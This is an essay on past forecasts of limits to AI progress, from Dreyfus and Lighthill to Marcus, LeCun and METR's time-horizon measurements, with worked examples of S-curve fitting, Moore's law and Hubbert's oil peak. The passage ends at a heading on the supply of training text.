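Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, gave reasons to expect limits on AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and developed them in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to explicit facts, but Dreyfus argued that human understanding does not work this way. He held that people see which facts matter because they have bodies, needs and long familiarity with the world. In his view, a programmer who tried to write this down would need rules for when each rule applies, then more rules for applying those, without end.

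In 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus cited, gave the example of the sentence "The box was in the pen," written about a toy box that a boy had been looking for. A reader knows that this pen is an enclosure for small children, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could enable a computer to work this out, but today's language models routinely do.

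Dreyfus was right about rules written by hand. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to type in common sense as explicit statements. After decades of work it held millions of them and still had nothing like a child's general understanding. But the title of Dreyfus's book refers to computers, and he had found a limit of only one design. A neural network also runs on a computer, and nobody has to write rules about boxes and pens for it, because training adjusts its weights until it handles such sentences.

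In a 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escaped some of his objections, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and bodies. Language models count against the strong version of this claim, since they have no bodies and can still choose the right meaning of "pen".

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus reported that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He replied that he had only been describing the programs of the time. That was true, but many readers had taken his report as a forecast.

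### Lighthill's explosion

In 1973 the British Science Research Council published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. He found the results disappointing and blamed much of this on combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play ten moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, must consider 35¹⁰ lines, or about 2.8 quadrillion. Lighthill thought programs could avoid this only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow problem. In a televised debate that year he defended the motion that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. Britain then cut most of its support for AI research.

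The calculation is right, but it applies to a program that examines every possibility. If one reply already shows that a move is bad, the program can ignore the other replies. Programmers knew this shortcut before Lighthill wrote. At best, it reduces the 2.8 quadrillion lines to about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million. The number of lines still grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead, but with about half the exponent.

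Learning helped much more. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out a few promising moves and estimate who was winning. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its 1997 chess match against Garry Kasparov, although Go has far more legal moves. In 2017 its successor AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. So the programs did need knowledge, as Lighthill thought, but people did not have to supply it. The combinatorial explosion remains, and nobody has calculated the outcome of perfect play in chess.

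### Moravec's one-year-old

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Seeing feels easy to us because so much of the brain does it without our noticing. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been improving seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning for only a very short time.

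Despite the word "impossible", Moravec treated this as a limit of computing power. In 1998 he estimated that doing the work of the human retina would take about a billion computer instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion. Robots of the time ran on a tiny fraction of that, and he expected them to improve as computers became cheaper.

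The order he described held for a long time. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion when no robot could reliably clear a table. But by July 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo had driven 100 million miles on public roads. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it often made mistakes. The same month, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing. Most did not finish, and the winner took two hours and 40 minutes and needed three battery changes.

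Computing power was probably not the only obstacle. A language model can learn from trillions of written words, but nobody has recorded hand movements on that scale. Whether the paradox holds also depends on which tasks one compares. Machines have easily done some perception tasks, such as reading barcodes, since the 1970s, while hardly any program had proved a famous conjecture, which takes abstract reasoning, before 2026.

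### Deep learning's wall

By 2022 many researchers believed that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would reach general intelligence if the networks were made larger and given more data and compute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, are observed regularities that might stop holding. They also measure how well a model predicts words, which he did not consider the same as understanding. He thought returns from scaling might already be diminishing, and recommended combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

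In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which did far better than its predecessor on a wide range of exams, so developers had not reached any limit on AI progress in 2022.

*Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) describes a language model with two billion weights that still got many long multiplications wrong after training on 50 million worked calculations. A pocket calculator doesn't make these mistakes, because it applies the same procedure to every digit. Marcus concluded that such models do not "truly understand" multiplication, however much data they get. Nobody can check that claim until someone says what would count as true understanding. A testable version would be that no language model, working without a calculator, will multiply five-digit numbers correctly 999 times in 1,000.

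### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a calculation in talks he gave in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then:

> P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). LeCun concluded that models of this kind were doomed without a redesign.

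The formula assumes that errors are independent. A model could instead make no errors on nine problems out of ten, and get one step in ten wrong on the other, which is beyond its ability. Its average error rate would still be 1% a step, but it would solve 90% of the problems, however long they are.

It also assumes that nobody ever corrects an error. Suppose that the model checks each step, catches some of its mistakes and redoes those steps until they pass. If the check never rejects a correct step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is:

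| Share of errors caught | Chance of 1,000 correct steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Engineers had made a similar mistake about noisy telephone lines before Shannon showed how much good codes could reduce errors. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long reasoning before answering, and these models often correct mistakes partway through by trying a different approach. They still produce one token at a time, so the change did not require the redesign LeCun had in mind.

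The formula is still a useful warning where errors go uncorrected. METR, a group that evaluates AI, measures software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that length reached about 16 hours in 2026. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% is a low standard and that nobody had published figures for 95% or 99%. If uncorrected errors occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task would have an 80% chance on tasks of about five hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

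### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning instead of more. Giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

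Alex Lawsen, a researcher who published a reply within days, pointed out that solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write down. Some puzzles in another set, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, so the models got zero for not solving them. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote one.

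The lack of room does not fully explain the failures, because they began at around 8 to 10 discs, and even 10 discs take only 1,023 moves, which would have fitted easily. LeCun's formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is a small, steady error rate. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 discs, 36% with 10, under 2% with 12 and practically none with 15, which looks like a collapse. This would not explain the shorter reasoning, which is the more interesting finding.

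In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant reported a 20-disc solution in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had separate copies of a small language model vote on each of the 1,048,575 moves, and every move was right. This refutes Apple's result if it is taken as a claim about any system built from language models, but not if it is taken as a claim about one model working alone, because people had divided up the problem and supplied the strategy.

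### The proofs of October and November 2026

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns long lists of equations that each give the difference between two unknown whole numbers, counted around a clock face with p hours. If all the equations can be true at once, they are easy to solve by choosing a value for one unknown and using the equations to work out the rest. If only 99% can be true at once, this method can fail, because a single bad equation can make every value worked out after it wrong. The conjecture is that in this case, for a large enough p, even finding values that satisfy 1% of the equations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

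In October, OpenAI released an AI model's proof of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on since about 2009. Earlier attempts had relied on two known ways of encoding information, and both had stalled. According to Aaronson's report of a lecture by Moshkovitz, the model invented a third, based on trees, that avoids the limitations of the other two. She described the new code as "alien craziness". Its invention is strong evidence against the idea that such systems can only rearrange what people have already written.

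On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a function governing how prime numbers thin out lie on one line, apart from a known set. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it within a day. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

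LeCun's formula shows why the checking mattered. A system that wrote 17 million lines straight through, making on average one uncorrected mistake per million lines, would produce a flawless proof about once in 24 million attempts.

Shortly before the proof, several people had described the Riemann hypothesis as out of reach. In August an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove it and failed, though Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports progress on a related question, with the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the critical line rising from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Thirty-five days before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao said that the problem needed "something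 beyond current AI", as Zvi recalls in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Tao may have been right if "current AI" meant publicly available models, since Alpöge used an internal one.

### Was the claim only about scaling?

Marcus called the Riemann result amazing but denied that it refuted him. He says his 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and that much of the recent progress comes from adding symbolic tools, such as programs that run code or verify answers. On this view, the successes support him because he had already recommended combining neural networks with symbols.

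He did recommend it in 2022, so he didn't invent this defence afterwards. Lean is also the kind of tool he meant. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts its strict, literal checker with an AI model's statistical workings. But a checker only accepts or rejects proofs, and someone or something else has to think of them. When OpenAI's model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, it produced an argument in ordinary language on 9 September, and the Lean version was not complete until 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

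Those cases show that a model can find a proof without using Lean. They don't show whether Lean, or something like it, was used to train the model by checking millions of practice proofs. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its training methods nor its failure rate, so the October results might be a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean in a subject where computers can check the answers. The training methods are still secret, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI used a general-purpose model, tried about 4,000 problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, at about three hours of heavy computation each.

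Marcus (2026) also argues, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, that the human contribution was essential and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler case he understood, but by his account Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that Alpöge was not yet expert in those parts of the argument. The failed attempt in August fits Marcus's view, but it is weak evidence because new ideas appeared between that attempt and the successful one. Anthropic could test the claim by giving the November model the problem without Alpöge's help, along with only the work mathematicians had published by the time he began.

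Another response to an AI success is to redefine the task. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who does not think the AI proof is mathematics, just as flying a helicopter to the top of Everest would not be mountaineering. If the aim of mathematics is for people to understand why something is true, she has a point, because nobody yet fully understands this proof. But sceptics who said that AI could not prove such theorems were talking about whether it could produce a proof.

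### Wording the claim so that someone can check it

A claim about scaling alone has to list what "alone" excludes. With the four blanks from the start of this account filled in, it might read:

> No neural network trained only to predict text (C) can prove any conjecture on a list published in advance (T), however large the network and its training data (A), if it cannot run programs, look things up, use a proof checker or get hints from a person (R).

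One success would refute the sceptic's claim, but nobody is likely to try, because developers now routinely give their best models further training and tools. The claim may therefore be true but irrelevant to any machine that people will build.

The further claim, that tools and not scaling explain the progress, needs a comparison. Researchers could take a small and a large model, trained in the same way, and test each with and without tools. These scores are invented:

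| System | Score if tools explain the progress | Score if scaling explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 10% | 10% |
| Small model with tools | 45% | 15% |
| Large model alone | 12% | 45% |
| Large model with tools | 50% | 50% |

Headlines about a new result report only the last row, which is the same in both columns. If only the large model with tools did well, each side would be half right, because success would require both size and tools. To find out what checkers contribute during training, a developer would also have to train two models with equal compute and let only one of them practise on problems that a program can mark. Few organisations besides the leading AI companies could afford to do this.

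Both sides would have to agree before the test on what counts as a tool. Otherwise, if an addition succeeds, the sceptic can call it symbolic and the enthusiast can call it scaling. Marcus has shown that he can make predictions precise enough to check. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid online work.

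## Can a ceiling be read off a growth curve?

Marcus based his 2022 essay on an argument about how deep learning works. A forecaster can also plot a technology's progress so far and look for signs that it is levelling off, without considering how the technology works. Many things grow along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they near a ceiling. Yeast in a jar of sugar water grows this way, slowing as the sugar runs short, and the share of American homes with a refrigerator followed the same pattern. If a technology follows such a curve, its early growth might seem to show where it will level off.

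### Two curves with the same beginning

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

> y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t0 is the time at which y reaches half of K. Growth is fastest at t0, which is the curve's inflection point. After t0, each year adds less than the year before.

Long before t0, the exponential term under the line is far larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the formula becomes:

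> y ≈ K · exp(−r·t0) · exp(r·t)

This is plain exponential growth from a starting value of K·exp(−r·t0). Early measurements can fix r and that product, but they can't fix K and t0 separately. A ceiling ten times as high gives the same early curve if its midpoint comes later by ln(10)/r. With r = 1 the delay is 2.30 units of time, so a curve with K = 100 and t0 = 5 starts almost exactly like one with K = 1,000 and t0 = 7.30:

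| Time | K = 100, t0 = 5 | K = 1,000, t0 = 7.30 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 27 | 36 | 37 |
| 6 | 73 | 214 | 272 |
| 10 | 99 | 937 | 14,841 |

At time 2 the first two columns differ by about 5%. A forecaster whose measurements are off by 10% can't tell them apart, although one ceiling is ten times the other. By time 4 the gap is easy to see, but the lower curve is already more than a quarter of the way to its ceiling.

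All the information about the ceiling comes from the slowdown in growth. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is r(1 − y/K), where y is the current level, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when y is close to zero. The growth rate has therefore fallen by only a twentieth when y is at 5% of the ceiling, and by half when y is at 50%.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis worked out how much data a forecaster needs to estimate a ceiling. They generated data from S-curves with known ceilings, added random errors, and fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to the results. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten.

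That is a respectable result, but it comes late, because something that has grown exponentially to half its ceiling has only one doubling left. The artificial data also came from true logistic curves, whereas someone studying an actual technology has to assume that it follows one.

### Moore's law and the forecasts of its end

A technology often consists of several methods, each of which takes over as the last one runs out. Suppose that five methods have ceilings of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, that they reach half of those ceilings at times 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and that their contributions add up. With r = 1 for each, the total is:

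| Time | Total | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | |
| 10 | 68 | 10 |
| 15 | 677 | 10 |
| 20 | 6,104 | 9 |
| 25 | 11,044 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 11,111 | 1.0 |

Up to time 20 this looks like steady exponential growth. A pessimist at time 15 could find the inflection point of the method then in use and correctly estimate its ceiling at 1,000, yet the total would still reach ten times that. An optimist at time 20 could extend the trend and expect about 60,000 by time 25, when the actual total would be 11,000. Both would have fitted the data well, but they also needed to know whether another method was coming, and the curve contains no information about that.

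Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Apple's M1 had 16 billion in 2020, about 23 doublings in 49 years. According to the Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the law held for more than half a century.

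Experts have repeatedly forecast the end of Moore's law, often with good physics. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* (1972), Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of Caltech calculated how small a transistor could get before its insulating layer broke down or current leaked straight through it. They concluded that a square centimetre of silicon might hold 10 to 100 million transistors. That was optimistic at the time, but Apple's M1 chip fits more than 10 billion into the same area. In 1999 physicists at Bell Labs found that the usual insulator, silicon dioxide, stops working below a thickness of about 0.7 nanometres, which chips would have come close to by 2012 on the trend of the time. By then manufacturers had switched to a hafnium-based insulator.

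The forecasters were often right about the methods then in use. Abbe's formula sets a smallest spacing for each wavelength of light, and chipmakers got below it by moving from 436 nanometres to 365, 248, 193 and eventually 13.5. Some component curves did flatten. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 million cycles a second in 1978 and its Pentium 4 at 3.8 billion in 2004, but the fastest desktop chips today run at only about 6 billion, because faster ones get too hot. Someone who predicted this slowdown in 2004 would have been right, but would have been wrong to conclude that chips were about to stop improving, since manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

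Moore's law has slowed. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that a doubling now took closer to two and a half years than two. Forecasts that the law will end may eventually prove right, but anyone who stopped investing in chips because of such a forecast in 1972 or 1999 would have done badly.

### How METR measures AI progress

AI's nearest equivalent to Moore's chart is METR's graph of time horizons, the task lengths at which AIs succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, partly because ordinary test scores can't go above 100% and so must level off even if AIs keep improving, whereas task length has no maximum.

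METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Written as odds, the curve is:

> odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take an AI with a horizon of two hours and suppose that β = 1. Its odds on a one-hour task are 2 to 1, or 67%, and its odds on a four-hour task are 1 to 2, or 33%. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is half an hour. (As a formula for probability this is a logistic curve too, but it relates success to task length and implies nothing about growth over time.)

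The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work by itself, as is often assumed. AIs usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

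METR first reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it moved from a set of 170 tasks to one of 228 and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024 (METR, 2026). Some of this apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks, because the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. But horizons have grown faster since 2024 on both sets, and Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics.

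### A sigmoid fitted to AI

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which reported a possible plateau in METR's data. They fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to the 15 state-of-the-art models from 2019 to November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

On METR's original tasks, the leading horizon rose by 38 minutes in the seven weeks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, by 44 minutes in the next 16 weeks and by 35 minutes in the 15 weeks after that. The fit picked up this pattern, in which growth measured in minutes looked steady or a little slower.

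METR's researchers had also considered a sigmoid, and by Ge and colleagues' account they found an inflection point far in the future. One reason METR gives for distrusting such fits is the identifiability problem. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The fit also depends on which errors are minimised. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves, so the few newest models dominate the fit. A 10% error on the last model in their sample counts as much as a 17-minute error on GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes. By this measure the sigmoid fits far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340, but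 the exponential was not fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

They also offer an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their second model, an AI's horizon is the product of two abilities:

> horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

The base ability comes mainly from training larger networks on more data, and the reasoning ability from the training in long written reasoning that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each ability follows its own sigmoid over time, weighted by γ1 and γ2. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. So reasoning took over just as the base was flattening, much as one wavelength of light took over from another in chipmaking. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then level off, unless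 a new breakthrough arrives.

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified model, in which several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. The product of two such sigmoids grows at first at twice the rate of either one, then at about the rate of one after the first inflection point, and it flattens after the second. Growth in this model can only slow down, which doesn't match the acceleration that METR measured. The fitted model can accelerate because the "1 +" in its formula means that reasoning has almost no effect until it takes off.

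The paper presents this as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and says that the data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. That conclusion is right, because the measurements are very uncertain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the sample, was 173 minutes with a confidence interval from 81 to 411, far from the 10% accuracy that Debecker and Modis's rule requires. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A version of the paper for the machine learning conference ICML drops the question mark from the title, and the new title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, claims more than the argument supports.

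### What happened next

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models of June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes on the data that Ge and colleagues used, so their single sigmoid implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Their two-part model allows a higher ceiling. If that model was near METR's trend of about six hours in June 2026, the reasoning factor could at most double that, giving a plateau of roughly 12 hours.

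METR's later estimates came out like this:

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025, revised in January | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |

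The whole interval for Opus 4.6 is above three hours, so the single sigmoid failed within weeks. A 12-hour plateau is compatible with the Opus 4.6 result but hard to reconcile with the Mythos result. In November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found some abilities still improving exponentially, more than five months after the later of the two fitted inflection points.

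Ge and colleagues could point to their exception for breakthroughs, but they did not specify what would count as one, so any model that beat the forecast could qualify. To make the forecast testable, they would need to name the breakthrough in advance, or at least describe how to recognise it without looking at the horizon.

People who extended the exponential also erred, in the other direction. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20, and she added a few hours in case growth was speeding up. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12.

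The failure of one sigmoid fit doesn't show that AI progress has no ceiling. Early exponential growth is compatible with a ceiling just above the latest measurement or one a thousand times higher, and Ge and colleagues could not have determined which from METR's data.

### When the test runs out first

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR had more tasks than ever, but too few of them were long. To find an AI's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it mostly solves and tasks that it mostly fails. If it solves some of the hardest tasks they have, they can still set a minimum for its horizon, but they have little evidence for a maximum.

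METR estimated that 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, when it added Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that METR needed tasks of 16 hours to five days and asked why it had added so few. The amount of work required is probably part of the reason. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so thirty 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of skilled work, more than two years for one person, and failed attempts don't count towards the average time. By the time the tasks are ready, the best AI's time horizon may have doubled several times.

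Some commentators said that Mythos had broken the graph. Marcus replied that this was true only at the 50% level, and that METR's existing tasks leave plenty of room at 80% or 95% success. His point is fair at 80%, which METR also reports. At very high levels, though, there are too few very short tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would take a great many of them, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends have been much alike.

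The November update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. A lack of long tasks is easier to fix than a ceiling on AI itself, but either can flatten the curve on a chart. If METR had kept its old tasks and reported only lengths it could measure well, its curve would have flattened at about 16 hours in 2026 and could have been mistaken for a sigmoid approaching AI's limit.

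### What the vertical axis measures

Ten-fold rises in the time horizon don't all represent the same gain in ability, even though they look the same on METR's chart, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an October critique by two Berkeley statisticians (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR's method assumes that a task gets harder for an AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AIs in their data, and it predicted successes better on results they had held back from the fitting. On this curve, difficulty rises steadily with length for very short tasks and for long ones, but is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes.

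An AI that can do a three-minute task is therefore already close to doing a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger improvement in ability. Some of the growth in METR's chart as models passed through that flat stretch may therefore reflect little improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. Neither way of estimating a horizon uses release dates, so the trend over time is a separate finding. Their result matters more for interpreting a bend in the curve. Nobody knows how steeply difficulty rises between tasks that take a day and tasks that take a month. If it barely rises there too, horizons could increase sharply with only modest gains in ability. If it rises more steeply, horizons could level off while AI kept improving as fast as before.

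Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI has units like that. Without them, Lewis argues, nobody can establish that AI ability as such is growing exponentially or stalling.

A fixed test makes the point concrete. Imagine a test made up entirely of four-hour tasks, with β = 1 as before. An AI with a horizon of h hours scores h/(h + 4):

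| Time horizon | Score on the four-hour test |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 80% |
| 64 hours | 94% |

If the horizon doubles at a constant rate forever, the score follows the logistic formula exactly. Its ceiling is 100%, and its inflection point is the day the horizon passes four hours. That date depends on how long the testers made the tasks. A forecaster could fit this curve and predict every future score correctly without learning anything about a limit on AI.

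Lewis's objection has less force against narrower claims. "Hours of skilled human work on software tasks that a computer can mark" is a meaningful quantity to someone deciding which programming jobs to hand over to AI, whether or not it tracks general ability. But it covers only a limited range of work. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) argues that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample of its own peers. METR had already listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real work. For instance, none involves dealing with other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. If the timed workers were uniformly slow, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would not change. The lack of realism is more serious, because ability at messy work could follow a different curve.

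METR's November update partly checked this. Newsroom America reports that the gains continued on tasks a computer can mark, but that models did worse on work that called for judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Horizons also look much shorter on a laboratory's actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

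## Can shortages of data, chips and power be foreseen?

A forecaster who can't find a ceiling in a growth curve can look for one in the supply of whatever the growth depends on. Someone who weighed the sugar in the jar at the start could estimate how much yeast it would support, without waiting for the yeast to slow down. The same method, applied to a technology, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much of an input exists, or how fast suppliers can produce it.
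2. Project how fast demand for it will grow.
3. Find the date when demand catches up with supply.
4. Ask what could replace the input, or reduce the need for it.

The third step is simple arithmetic. If supply stays at S while demand starts at D and grows by a factor of g each year, they meet after:

> years = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

If supply is 100 times demand and demand doubles every year, demand will reach supply in 6.6 years. Doubling the supply adds only one year. The fourth step is much harder because it depends on what people will invent.

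### Hubbert's peak

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, told a meeting of the American oil industry that US oil production would soon peak. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, so Hubbert drew it as a bell-shaped curve. The area under the curve is all the oil that companies will ever extract. He took that total from geologists' estimates, so, unlike someone fitting an S-curve, he did not have to guess the ceiling from the growth so far.

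On a symmetrical curve, the peak comes when half the oil is gone. By 1956, companies had extracted about 52 billion barrels and were adding about 2.5 billion a year. If the total was 150 billion barrels, they would reach the halfway mark of 75 billion in about nine years, around 1965. Hubbert also tried a total of 200 billion. The extra 50 billion equalled eight more fields the size of East Texas, then the largest in the country outside Alaska, but it delayed the peak only until about 1970.

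US oil production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Companies then began to extract oil from shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock by pumping in water and sand at high pressure. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024.

Geologists had long known that the shale held oil, but nobody could get it out at a profit. Hubbert's total was therefore a limit on what the methods of his time could extract, and it held for nearly four decades. His reputation for success is also partly luck, since the 1970 date came from the higher of his two totals. He expected world production to peak in about 2000, but the world now produces more oil than it did then.

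### How much text is there?

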